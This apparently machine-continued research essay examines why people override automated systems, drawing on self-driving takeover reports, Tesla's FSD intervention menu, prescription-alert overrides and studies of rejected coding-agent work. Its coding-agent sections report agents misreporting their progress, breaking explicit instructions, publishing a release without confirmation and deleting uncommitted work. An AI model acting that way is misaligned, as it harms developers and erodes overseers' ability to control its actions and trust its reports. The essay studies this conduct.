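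False positives are the most mixed group because their definition combines "subjective discomfort", which may be a matter of taste, with caution, which points to a safety override. Seegert and colleagues attribute all six to the driver's lack of trust in the system. This is plausible for the five that involved approaching an object, because the system had often lost track of objects on other occasions. But they did not ask the driver, and they concede that recorded data alone leaves out what the driver intended. They suggest interviews after each drive or short notes made at the time of the takeover.

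They also call the labels subjective. The expert had to judge whether the car "would likely have recovered" without help, which nobody can observe for most events. With 30 events on one route, judging a few of them differently would change the proportions considerably.

### Replaying the scene without the takeover

Replay does the same job by simulation. It has four steps:

1. The car records its own position and speed, along with those of everyone it has detected nearby.
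2. Engineers load the scene just before the takeover into a simulator and delete the human's braking or steering.
3. The driving software controls the simulated car from that point, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements or follow a model of how people react.
4. The simulator checks whether the car touches anything, and engineers count the contacts.

Wang and Zhou simulated a human driver before the takeover, whereas replay simulates the car after it.

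Google used the method for its first disengagement report, in December 2015. Its cars had driven 424,331 miles in autonomous mode, with 341 reportable disengagements. In 272 of them the car had detected a failure. In the other 69 the test driver had taken over and Google judged that safe operation required it. The simulated replays predicted contact in 13 of the 69, including two with traffic cones. Google reported the remaining 56 because the car's behaviour in the replays, such as failing to yield to a pedestrian, could cause a contact in other circumstances. Its test for "safe operation" therefore covered more than predicted collisions, but still relied on the simulator.

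Waymo later included simulated contacts in its safety record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with a human at the wheel in the Phoenix area during 2019, plus 65,000 miles without one in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. It lists 47 contacts, including 18 real ones and 29 that occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the human had not taken over. If Waymo had counted only real contacts, the human drivers' successful interventions would have made the software look safer than it was.

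Replay therefore estimates the outcome that override logs usually lack, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about what other road users would do. Suppose an automated car is turning left across the path of an oncoming car and needs another 2.3 seconds to clear the lane. The oncoming car is 30 metres away and moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The test driver stops the turn, and engineers later replay the scene with the turn completed. In this example, the oncoming car decelerates at 6 metres per second squared if its driver brakes.

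| Assumed behaviour of the oncoming driver | Time to reach the turning car's path | Replay result |
|---|---|---|
| Does not brake, as recorded | 2.0 seconds | Contact |
| Starts braking after 1.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds | Contact |
| Starts braking after 1 second | 2.4 seconds | No contact |

Changing the assumed reaction time by half a second changes whether the simulation shows that this takeover prevented a crash. Replaying the recorded movements can also mislead, because they were partly a response to the takeover. The oncoming driver kept going because the automated car had stopped, so a replay could show a crash that the driver might have avoided. A replay can also hide a crash. If a cyclist swerved to safety when the test driver braked hard, repeating the swerve removes the cyclist from the simulated car's path.

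The recording can also have gaps. When Autoware lost track of the bus, it dropped the bus from its list of objects. A replay built from that list would show an empty road and no contact, although the driver had prevented a collision. Engineers can avoid this by reconstructing the scene from the raw camera and laser data, but they first have to notice that something is missing.

Even a perfect replay of the drive without the takeover would not show why the driver took over. If the replay shows no contact, the driver may have disliked the route, corrected a harmless mistake, grown tired of waiting, or feared a crash that was never going to happen. If it shows contact, the driver may still have taken over for a reason other than safety. For example, a driver who leaves the planned route for a prettier road may unknowingly avoid a cyclist the car had not detected.

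The gap is widest for rare but severe dangers. When drivers take over because of a 1% chance of a crash, a company that filtered its log by contact would discard nearly all of these safety overrides. Engineers could instead estimate the risk by running each scene many times with varied reactions. This estimate would be closer to *h*, the harm the driver expected, though the driver's estimate may differ from the real risk.

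Disengagements motivated by preference or convenience are harder to identify than those motivated by safety. A simulator can calculate how hard the car would have braked, or how long it would have waited at the junction, but not whether the driver would have minded.

### Why California dropped the reports

The DMV at first planned to keep disengagement reports, and its draft rules of April 2025 expanded them. The industry collectively opposed the expansion. A revised draft in December 2025 replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* attributes this change to comments asking it to avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". The state approved the final version on 28 April 2026, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*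 (DMV, 2026).

The companies had argued that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that do not indicate a system failure. The California DMV accepted this and concluded that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The argument is valid to a point, since the old counts did mix very different kinds of takeovers. But the companies also had an interest in the outcome, because the public had been using those counts to judge them.

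Under the final rule in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company testing with a driver must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. The rule defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, even if its performance is only degraded. Companies testing without a driver must report when a vehicle becomes immobilised.

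The new reports describe each event more precisely. Companies must file them monthly, give the date, time and coordinates of each event, and classify its cause using fixed categories, such as software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. The DMV can also demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before the event. Companies must start reporting 120 days after the rules take effect.

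Companies must report every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened, so they can no longer leave one out because its replay ended without a crash. They still have to decide whether a failure occurred, so they now have some of the discretion in interpreting "malfunction" that they used to have in interpreting "requires".

The meaning of "malfunction" could greatly change the number of disengagements reported. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021. The study attributed 69% to insufficiencies, where the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation, and 14% to faults, where a component breaks or software does not work as intended. If "malfunction" means only a fault, most of these events would be left out of the new reports. The categories for weather and other road users suggest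 that the DMV means something broader, but the definition does not make this clear.

In one of the Autoware takeovers, the van was turning left when an oncoming car with right of way emerged from behind a bus, too late for the van to react, and the safety driver intervened. The sensors had worked correctly, and the planning software had no way to anticipate the hidden car. This was clearly a safety override, but a company that interpreted "malfunction" narrowly could leave it out of its disengagement report.

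## Asking the person for a reason

The most direct way to learn why someone overrode a system is to ask them. California's disengagement reports had no field for the driver's motive, but Tesla's cars and much of doctors' prescribing software prompt the user to pick one from a fixed menu of options, called reason codes. The codes are useful only if the menu contains the real reason and the person bothers to choose it. In medicine, researchers can also compare the override with the patient's record.

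### Tesla's takeover menu

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver supervises. Since 2023, drivers have been able to send the company a voice message after a takeover. According to Electrek, the prompt for this message used to disappear after a few seconds if the driver ignored it.

In April 2026, FSD version 14.3.2 added four buttons: Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. TeslaMagz's *Tesla revises takeover reporting in Full Self-Driving v14.3.2* reports that Tesla replaced Other with Navigation a few days later because owners had complained that the first menu covered few of their problems. By 1 May, Tesla had renamed Comfort to Discomfort and replaced the large pop-up in the centre of the screen with a smaller panel. The new panel displays the question "Why did you intervene?" and leaves the other controls usable, according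 to Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026).

The April update also removed the timeout. The panel had no dismiss button, so it stayed on the screen, even when the car was in Park, until the driver chose an option or recorded a message. Drivers soon found that double-tapping the microphone button recorded an empty voice note and cleared the panel. Malik reports in *Tesla Closes Loophole That Let Drivers Skip FSD Disengagement Feedback* that Tesla later closed another shortcut, a double tap on the scroll wheel.

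Three of the four options can each cover more than one type of override.

| Option | Why a driver might choose it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The car is about to hit a cyclist | Safety override |
| Discomfort | The car brakes so late that the driver fears a crash | Safety override |
| Discomfort | The car brakes more sharply than the driver likes | Preference override |
| Navigation | The car heads for a closed road | Fault correction |
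| Navigation | The driver likes another route | Preference override |
| Preference | The driver wants a different parking space | Preference override |
| Preference | The car parks slowly and the driver is late | Convenience override |

The Navigation option helps engineers find route errors that would have been hidden under Other. But the menu has no option for saving time or for taking over when the car did nothing wrong. TeslaMagz gives the example of a driver who takes over to back into a charging space, which FSD could not yet do. The driver must still pick a reason, and many owners pick Preference even when they have no complaint. One owner on a Cybertruck forum always takes over at the destination to park in a particular spot, and so is asked for a reason twice on every outing. Another owner there said version 14.3.3 has a Parking option.

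Drivers also disagree about the meaning of "Critical". Teslarati's *Tesla Summon got insanely good in FSD v14.3.2* (2026) describes how its writer took over when the car signalled left at the exit of a car park where left turns were illegal. He chose Critical because the turn broke the law and cut across several lanes of traffic, but other drivers told him he should not have chosen it. The takeover was a safety override if he expected a collision, and a fault correction if he only expected a ticket.

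A written definition would settle some of these disputes. The owner-run *FSD Community Tracker* counts a disengagement as critical if it prevents the car from having an accident, running a red light or stop sign, driving on the wrong side of the road, or doing something else unsafe. It treats disengagements for wrong lanes, merging problems and courtesy to other drivers as non-critical. This definition still does not isolate safety overrides, because running a red light at an empty junction may endanger nobody.

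### Careless answers and rare dangers

Some owners say they answer carelessly on purpose. In *Massive UI bug and workaround*, the forum thread about the panel, two people say they press Critical to clear the screen, and one of them hopes Tesla will notice the bad data. Another, cybergriz, complains of forgetting the reason for a takeover before noticing the question. These accounts, like the random tapping that Electrek describes, are anecdotes from annoyed customers and do not show how common careless answering is.

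A little careless tapping can make the label for a rare event unreliable. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 takeovers are critical and that drivers label all five correctly. In 8% of the other 995, or about 80 takeovers, the driver taps one of the four options at random, so about 20 are labeled Critical. The log would then contain about 25 takeovers marked Critical, but only 5 would be critical. The same tapping would barely affect the reliability of the Preference label if most takeovers belong in that category.

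These numbers are invented, but the problem grows as the software improves, because real emergencies become rarer while the tapping continues. Tesla could reduce the problem by having reviewers watch the recordings of the 25 marked cases, which is far less work than watching all 1,000. Reviewers would still miss any emergency that a shaken driver had labelled Preference.

Tesla does not appear to have published how it uses the labels in training, or any test of their accuracy. In its release notes of September 2026, republished in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), Tesla asks drivers to help improve the software by selecting a reason, without further explanation.

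In June 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that parking at the destination was "by far the biggest reason" for interventions and that critical ones were "extremely rare". Electrek's *Tesla teases new FSD features* (2026) notes that he gave no data. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, says in *FSD Intervention Data* (2026) that the finding came from the menu, but the words Electrek quotes from Musk do not mention it. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, in November Tesla claimed a 25-fold drop in critical interventions for FSD version 15 without giving the baseline.

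These claims are hard to interpret if they rely on the menu. If drivers stopped pressing Critical just to clear the panel, the number of critical labels in the example above would fall from 25 to 5 per 1,000 takeovers, even though the car had not changed.

### Alerts about prescriptions

Prescribing software compares a doctor's order with information such as the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it detects a possible danger. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by keeping the order as it is.

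Overriding a drug alert means going ahead despite a warning, whereas taking over control of a car from its software tends to be the cautious choice. All four types of override still occur with drug alerts. A doctor may keep the order because the patient would be in danger without the drug (a safety override), or because the alert relies on an allergy entered by mistake (a fault correction). A doctor may also prefer the familiar drug to an equally good substitute (a preference override), or dismiss the alert to avoid reading it (a convenience override).

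Doctors override most alerts in many systems. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that the high rates have raised concerns about patient safety. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of US primary care practices between 2009 and 2011, doctors and other prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts about drug interactions. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at a specialist hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

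The primary care practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, which probably lowered their rate. The gap between 60% and 92% therefore need not mean that the hospital doctors were more careless.

The specialist hospital's log also contains reasons, which the researchers had to regroup by theme before they could count them.

| Recorded reason | Share of overrides | Evidence to look for in the record |
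|---|---|---|
| Will monitor for the interaction, as recommended | 33.0% | Later tests or notes |
| Would adjust the dose as recommended if a reaction occurred | 27.1% | A reaction, followed by a new dose |
| The patient has already tolerated the combination | 25.7% | Earlier prescriptions for both drugs |
| None | 13% | None |
| Free text | 0.6% | Depends on the text |

In the first two rows, which make up 60% of the overrides, the doctor kept the order but promised to follow part of the alert's advice. If the promises were sincere, many of those alerts were useful. A log that stores only "overridden" would record them as failures.

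The promises may also be insincere. "Will monitor" is an easy answer for a doctor in a hurry, and it sounds more responsible than "I didn't read this". To check it, a reviewer has to find out whether the doctor ordered the relevant test, but that is imperfect evidence because the doctor might have ordered it anyway.

Other menus collect even less information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examines a system in Saudi Arabia that offered doctors eleven reasons for overriding an alert. Doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. That code only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert, so 81% of overrides have no usable reason. A few doctors typed an explanation instead, and 68% of those explanations were nonsense.

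### How reviewers judge an override

Adjudication is a later judgment, by people who did not make the decision, of whether an override was justified. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes one procedure:

1. The researchers chose 20 medication alerts that doctors often overrode, and left out kinds that are hard to judge, such as those without specific dose limits.
2. They drew random cases, some in which the doctor had overridden the alert and some in which the doctor had not.
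3. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse each reviewed the 382 cases independently.
4. The three then discussed the cases and agreed on a verdict.

The reviewers judged the alert separately from the doctor's response, because a doctor can respond badly to a good alert or sensibly to a useless one. They labeled a case "nondecidable" when they could not tell from the record why the doctor made that choice. A reason code could have resolved some of these cases.

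In the study, many doctors cancelled an order when the alert appeared and then placed the same order again. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A log that stores only the first click would record these overrides as acceptances.

Reviewers who work independently can disagree, and the final consensus hides how often they did. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

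κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reviewer calls 70% of overrides appropriate, they would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which is only about half of the possible improvement over chance. A developer who trains on such verdicts should expect a fair number of them to be debatable.

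The share of overrides that reviewers consider appropriate depends on the kind of alert. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers approved 338 of 496 overrides of interaction alerts (68.2%). In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers approved 85 of 289 overrides of alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys (29.4%).

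Most of the justified overrides in the kidney study involved a test result that had dipped or fluctuated below the limit for a drug. For the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide, for example, the limit was 30 millilitres per minute of creatinine clearance, which measures how fast the kidneys filter the blood. If a patient's result falls to 28 during a brief illness and then recovers, a reviewer may reasonably decide that the doctor was right to continue the drug. But the reviewer has seen the later results, and the doctor may only have guessed well.

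The two percentages can't be used to compare alert types directly, because the reviewers in the two studies applied different criteria. The interaction study also took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so its 68.2% may not hold for other prescribers.

An inappropriate override also does not necessarily injure the patient. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides in the interaction study, 34 raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin, and 26 raised the risk of heart damage. These risks follow from the drugs' known effects. To find out how many patients were harmed, researchers would have to track them afterwards and compare them with similar patients whose doctors had heeded the alert.

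The reviewers' verdict doesn't reveal the doctor's motive either. If a doctor dismisses a kidney alert unread and the patient's test result turns out to have been a brief dip, reviewers would call this convenience override appropriate. Another doctor might read the alert carefully and keep the drug, wrongly believing that the patient would be in danger without it. That is a safety override, but reviewers would call it inappropriate. A log needs both the doctor's honest reason and the reviewers' verdict to distinguish all these cases.

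### Training a filter to silence alerts

A hospital that wants fewer interruptions could train a filter on its override log to hide alerts that doctors will probably override, much as GitHub's filter held back unwelcome code suggestions. The training labels would determine which alerts the filter hides.

The table is a rough illustration using numbers from the interaction and kidney studies. It applies the reviewers' verdicts to all overrides of each kind, which is a large assumption given how the researchers drew their samples.

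| Out of 100 alerts | Interaction alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts the alert | 40 | 22 |
| Doctor overrides it appropriately | 41 | 23 |
| Doctor overrides it inappropriately | 19 | 55 |

A filter trained on all overrides would silence the kidney alerts first, because doctors overrode 78 of them and only 60 of the interaction alerts. But 55 of the 78 kidney overrides were mistakes, so the filter would hide many warnings that doctors should have followed. A filter trained to predict only appropriate overrides would silence the interaction alerts first, because 41 of the interaction overrides were appropriate, compared with 23 of the kidney overrides.

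A real filter would work with individual patients and might separate brief dips in kidney function from lasting disease, but only if its labels distinguished the two. When doctors override alerts for both kinds of patient, a filter trained on all overrides has no basis for treating them differently.

Details about the prescriber can make an alert filter worse. In the kidney study, 40 of the 584 prescribers who triggered kidney alerts accounted for almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them. A filter given the prescriber's identity could predict overrides accurately by hiding alerts from those 40 people. They would get fewer warnings because they had overridden so many, whether or not those overrides were right.

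Before a filter can be trained only on justified overrides, people must decide which ones are justified. The interaction study's reviewers examined only 496 of almost 15,000 overrides, and the kidney study's examined 289 of 3,221. A few hundred reliable labels may be too few to train a filter that covers many drugs. A hospital could instead use them to test a filter trained on the larger log, by counting how many inappropriately overridden alerts it would have hidden.

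### Designing the question

A designer who wants better reasons has to decide whether to require an answer, when and how often to ask, and how people should answer.

Requiring a reason hides how much information is missing. In the Saudi log, 37.7% of overrides lack a reason, but an analyst can still calculate how common a particular reason might be. If another 10% of all overrides had the code for that reason and all recorded codes were honest, it would account for between 10% and 47.7% of overrides. A forced menu replaces the blanks with answers that may be random, so the analyst can no longer calculate this range. A "skip" button would therefore improve Tesla's data, even though it would reduce the number of labels. Optional answers have their own bias, since people who feel strongly about a takeover are probably more likely to explain it.

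A forced question can also change how often people override. In the model of the decision to override, answering the menu adds to *c*, the effort of intervening. If the reasons for a takeover add up to 3 and *s* is 1, raising *c* from 2 to 2.5 lowers the chance of a takeover from 73% to 62%. Some of the lost takeovers would be precautionary. Version 14.3.3 added a further deterrent, an on-screen counter of the distance driven since the last intervention. TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3* quotes Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, who warned that it "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary". Nobody seems to have measured whether the menu or the counter reduces takeovers.

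The best time to ask depends on how dangerous it is to answer. Tesla's panel appears just after a takeover, when the driver may need to concentrate on the road. A tester quoted by Tesla North likes the smaller panel because it allows an answer "later when I'm ready", but cybergriz forgets the reason by then. Tesla could ask when the car is parked and show a short video of each takeover as a reminder. The video might also change what the driver remembers, for example by showing a cyclist the driver never noticed.

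Doctors can usually give a reason at once without endangering anyone. But answering then delays the order, so they have an incentive to click whichever answer is quickest.

Answers from a short menu are easy to count, but free text can capture reasons the designer did not foresee. Teslarati's writer wants more concrete options, such as "Traveling Too Fast" and "Incorrect Maneuver". Drivers would probably apply these more consistently than "Critical". However, these options describe the car's behaviour rather than the driver's motive, as do the technical categories in California's reports.

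A menu could instead ask directly about the differences between the types:

- Did you expect harm if the system continued?
- Was the system's action wrong, or did you just want something else?
- Would you have let it continue if you had had more time?

Three questions are too many to ask after every takeover, and the Saudi entries suggest that people will not reliably type an explanation either. Voice notes take less effort, and several owners in the forum thread said they had given Tesla useful ones when the system was optional. A person or a language model must then label each recording.

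Longer questions would be tolerable if drivers were asked after only a random sample of takeovers. With 1,000 honest answers from such a sample, the estimated share of each type would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Tesla's FSD has nearly half a million active subscribers, according to Electrek. If each took over once a day, Tesla could collect about 1,000 answers daily by asking after one takeover in 500.

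Sampling works badly for rare events. If 5 takeovers in 1,000 are critical, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about five of them, so Tesla would also need to look for emergencies in other ways, such as by checking for hard braking or collecting voluntary reports. Training may also require a label for every entry, but a sample labels only a few. A developer could train a classifier on the sampled answers and use it to guess the rest, but the guesses would be unreliable wherever different motives can produce the same recorded events.

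Researchers should also choose a sample that fits their purpose. Because a few prescribers triggered almost half of the kidney alerts, a random sample of overrides would be weighted towards their habits. Such a sample is suitable for estimating how many overrides are unjustified. To learn how a typical doctor uses the alerts, researchers should take the same number of overrides from each doctor, or watch a few doctors at work and interview them afterwards, as Bell and colleagues did.

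## Classifying rejections of coding agents' work

Programmers who reject a coding agent's work seldom see a menu of reasons like Tesla's, but their next message to the agent often explains what was wrong. Researchers have used these messages, and comments on proposed code changes, to infer why the work was rejected.

Most of them follow the same four steps:

1. They write a codebook, which is a list of labels with definitions and examples.
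2. Two or more people label the same small sample independently, and the researchers measure how often they agree.
3. The people settle their disagreements, and the researchers test language models against the agreed labels.
4. One of the models labels everything else.

The last step saves a lot of work. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 hours labelling 326 rejected code changes by hand, or about 18 minutes each. But the model's labels can be much less reliable than human labels.

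### Pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* is a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, containing more than 229,000 user messages as of September 2026. The sessions come from programmers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting commits (sets of changes saved to a project). About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

The codebook sorts each message by whether it is pushback, meaning that it corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the agent's work:

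- **Correction:** the user redirects the agent, supplies missing information or changes the requirements ("I said X not Y").
- **Rejection:** the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead ("undo that").
- **Failure report:** the user says that the result does not work ("I get a 404 now").
- **Non-pushback:** the user moves on, asks a question or adds a task.

Interruptions form a separate category. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns and interrupted another 4.5%.

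Two people independently labelled 90 messages and agreed on 80 of them (kappa 0.83). The model that labelled the full collection did worse, matching the agreed label for 67 of 100 test messages, or 79 if it only had to tell pushback from non-pushback. A stronger model scored 74 and 83 but would have cost far more, because the model has to read all of the conversation that precedes each message.

The model mislabels 21 of every 100 messages, so the pushback rate of 46% is uncertain. The true rate would be about 25% if every error were an ordinary message mistaken for pushback, and about 67% if every error were missed pushback. The 46% figure is roughly right only if the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which is plausible but unproven. The split between corrections, rejections and failure reports is even less certain, because the model gets a third of those labels wrong.

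Even perfect labels would record only how users pushed back, not why. "Undo that" could follow a deleted database, a broken function or a color the user dislikes, and it would be a rejection in each case. Corrections are just as mixed, because the codebook includes users who change their minds. One of its examples, "on second thought, skip the tests", is a convenience override if the user only wants to avoid the wait.

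The agent's last action before an interruption can narrow down the user's motive a little. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. In those turns, the user was probably objecting to the plan itself, but the plan may have been dangerous, mistaken or not what the user had in mind.

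*SWE-chat* also tracks what happened to the code that agents wrote. About 59% of the lines ended up in commits, up from 44% in the first release of the data in April 2026. The later release covers more than three times as many projects and a different mix of agents, so the increase may not mean that the agents improved. Programmers deleted about 30% of the lines before committing. When the researchers checked 100 of these deletions, 92 had not reappeared in the commit in any form.

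When a programmer deletes a line the agent wrote, the override comes with no message, so the motive is even harder to infer. Entire.io's logs also omit the most complete rejections. It stores a session's log with the commit, so a programmer who abandons everything the agent wrote leaves no record.

To recover more than the form of an objection, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses language models to read a recorded session and write down what the user wanted and their criteria for accepting or rejecting the work. A simulated user then applies these criteria to a new agent. For example, if the real user complained that the agent had committed code too early, the simulated user should complain only if the new agent does the same.

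To test this, they replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and one told to avoid them. The version told to avoid them scored higher in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half. That figure was only 56% when a simulated user followed a script of the recorded messages. The inferred criteria therefore seem to capture some of what users objected to. But they are about the task, such as a rule that a fix must not skip the failing test, and they don't necessarily show whether the user feared harm or disliked the result.

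### From 29,896 episodes to 16,118

A complaint in one message may refer to an instruction given five messages earlier. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, therefore looked for whole episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. They used 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from the first release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies share some of their data. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

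The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 possible episodes, each with quotations as evidence. When the researchers inspected 100 of them, they found that its claims were often overstated. They then had the model judge every episode again, only on whether the quotations supported the claim. This second pass kept 16,118 episodes, or 54%.

In 42% of the discarded episodes, the model had mostly applied its own standard for how an agent should behave. For example, it might treat acting without asking first as a fault, even though the developer had not complained. The other 58% depended on information that was not in the log. Most often, the model treated something as not done when the agent might have done it outside the visible chat.

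The second pass seems to have worked well. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. But judging by the number discarded, a model asked to find users' objections in a single pass will also report objections that users never made.

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta (2026) look for misbehaviour whether or not the user objected. They studied hundreds of sessions that engineers had marked "Dislike" and derived categories such as ignored instructions, unrequested changes and endless loops. Their classifiers then flagged 29% of 42,920 sessions. They aim to correct the agent while it is working, so catching errors that nobody has noticed makes sense. But these flags can't replace an override log, because many users in the flagged sessions may have been content.

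Tang and colleagues labelled each episode by symptom, cause, outcome and resolution. The most common symptoms were breaking an explicit instruction (38% of episodes), misreading what the developer wanted (27%) and misreporting the agent's progress (23%). An episode can have more than one symptom.

The cause axis covers why the agent went wrong, such as an ambiguous request or a forgotten instruction, not why the developer objected. The model answered "cannot determine" on this axis for 27% of episodes.

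### How much damage the agents did

The outcome axis includes severity, which comes closest to separating safety overrides from the rest.

| Severity | Share of 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| No damage or wasted effort | 0.08% |
| Cost only effort or trust | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| Not visible in the log | 0.91% |

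In most of the 11 worst episodes, the agent went beyond what the developer had authorised. One agent published a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

Severity measures the damage that occurred, so it doesn't count damage that a safety override prevented. If a developer stops an agent that is about to wipe a database, the developer loses only effort. The 90.50% could therefore include many successful safety overrides, and the 0.07% should not be read as the share of objections that were safety overrides.

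Severity was also the label the model got wrong most often. It matched the experts' verdict in 64 of 100 test episodes, though the two experts had agreed with each other in only 71. The errors probably inflate the largest category, effort or trust. If the model put about 90 of the 100 test episodes in that category, the same share as in the full data, then at most 10 of its 36 errors could be elsewhere. At least 26 of the 90 would be wrong, and the experts would have put no more than 74 episodes in the category. Some of the other episodes may have been harmless, but some probably involved damage.

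Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two models' labels differed mainly on whether an episode had only wasted effort or had also caused reversible damage. Both models classified fewer than 2% of episodes as hard-to-reverse damage. This supports the conclusion that such damage is rare, but it doesn't confirm the count of 11, because 2% of the full set would be 322 episodes.

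The study also deliberately excludes preferences, because chat logs cannot reliably show them. Some were still included, since a developer can state a preference as an instruction, such as asking for minimal code. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how common preference overrides are.

The data also omit silent rejections, where a developer fixes the agent's code by hand or throws it away without comment. This probably distorts the shares of the symptoms, because people tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction but may quietly fix a small bug themselves.

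Developers usually don't reply to code review comments from AI tools either. They had replied to 31,073 (9%) of the 332,693 CodeRabbit comments that Lin and colleagues started with. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, 1,056 (7%) of 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply.

Replies make it possible to separate preferences from errors. The codebook of Lin and colleagues has a label for personal coding preferences, which covers 18.3% of the rejected comments. Another 43.3% wrongly reported a defect. Their model agreed with the human labels fairly well (a kappa of 0.74). But these percentages describe only the developers who replied.

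### Rejected pull requests

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code, which the maintainers can merge or close. Closing it leaves a clear record of the rejection, but nobody has to give a reason.

Three studies sampled rejected pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset covering five coding agents. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 unmerged bug fixes and found 14 reasons for rejection. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared 654 rejections, 109 from each agent and 109 from human programmers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 353 rejections into three broad groups.

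The table combines their categories. "Defects" includes failed tests, poor design, and changes that were too large or in the wrong place. "Context or priority" includes duplicates, outdated changes, experiments, and requests that nobody followed up.

| Sample | Defects | Context or priority | Other | No stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abujadallah and colleagues: 306 agent fixes | 53 (17%) | 76 (25%) | 26 (8%) | 151 (49%) |
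| Nakashima and colleagues: 545 by agents | 34 (6%) | 124 (23%) | 11 (2%) | 376 (69%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues: 109 by humans | 10 (9%) | 31 (28%) | 0 | 68 (62%) |
| Peralta and colleagues: 353 by agents | 126 (36%) | 110 (31%) | 0 | 117 (33%) |

Known defects don't account for much more than a third of rejections in any of the samples. A pull request can be rejected because someone else fixed the bug first or because the project changed direction, and neither shows that the code was bad. In most of the 26 "other" cases in the first row, the agent crashed, became unreachable or produced no code.

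The share of rejections without a stated reason varies between studies partly because they accept different evidence. Peralta and colleagues removed pull requests that no human had commented on, and they counted a failed automated test as a reason. Nakashima and colleagues kept uncommented requests and relied on the review discussion. People also give little explanation when they reject human work, so the lack of stated reasons is not unique to agents' work.

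Some of these rejections are not overrides. In 53 of the 306 fixes, the pull request closed automatically because nobody had responded for a set period. The agent Devin closes its own requests after seven days without activity, and inactivity accounts for 32% of its rejections in the comparison by Nakashima and colleagues. In the same comparison, 16 of the agents' requests were experiments that nobody intended to merge.

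The labels are debatable. The two people who labelled the 306 fixes disagreed on 93 of them (a kappa of 0.605), and a third researcher helped settle them. Peralta and colleagues reached a kappa of about 0.90, probably in part because three broad groups are easier to apply than 14 reasons.

Explained rejections may also differ from unexplained ones. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) analysed 600 unmerged pull requests by hand in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), they attributed most of the rejections to reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also describes a study that included only rejected requests with review comments and found that the main reason for rejection was code that did not work. One explanation is that reviewers are more likely to comment when the code is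 broken. If so, assuming that silent rejections have the same causes as explained ones would overstate the number of defects.

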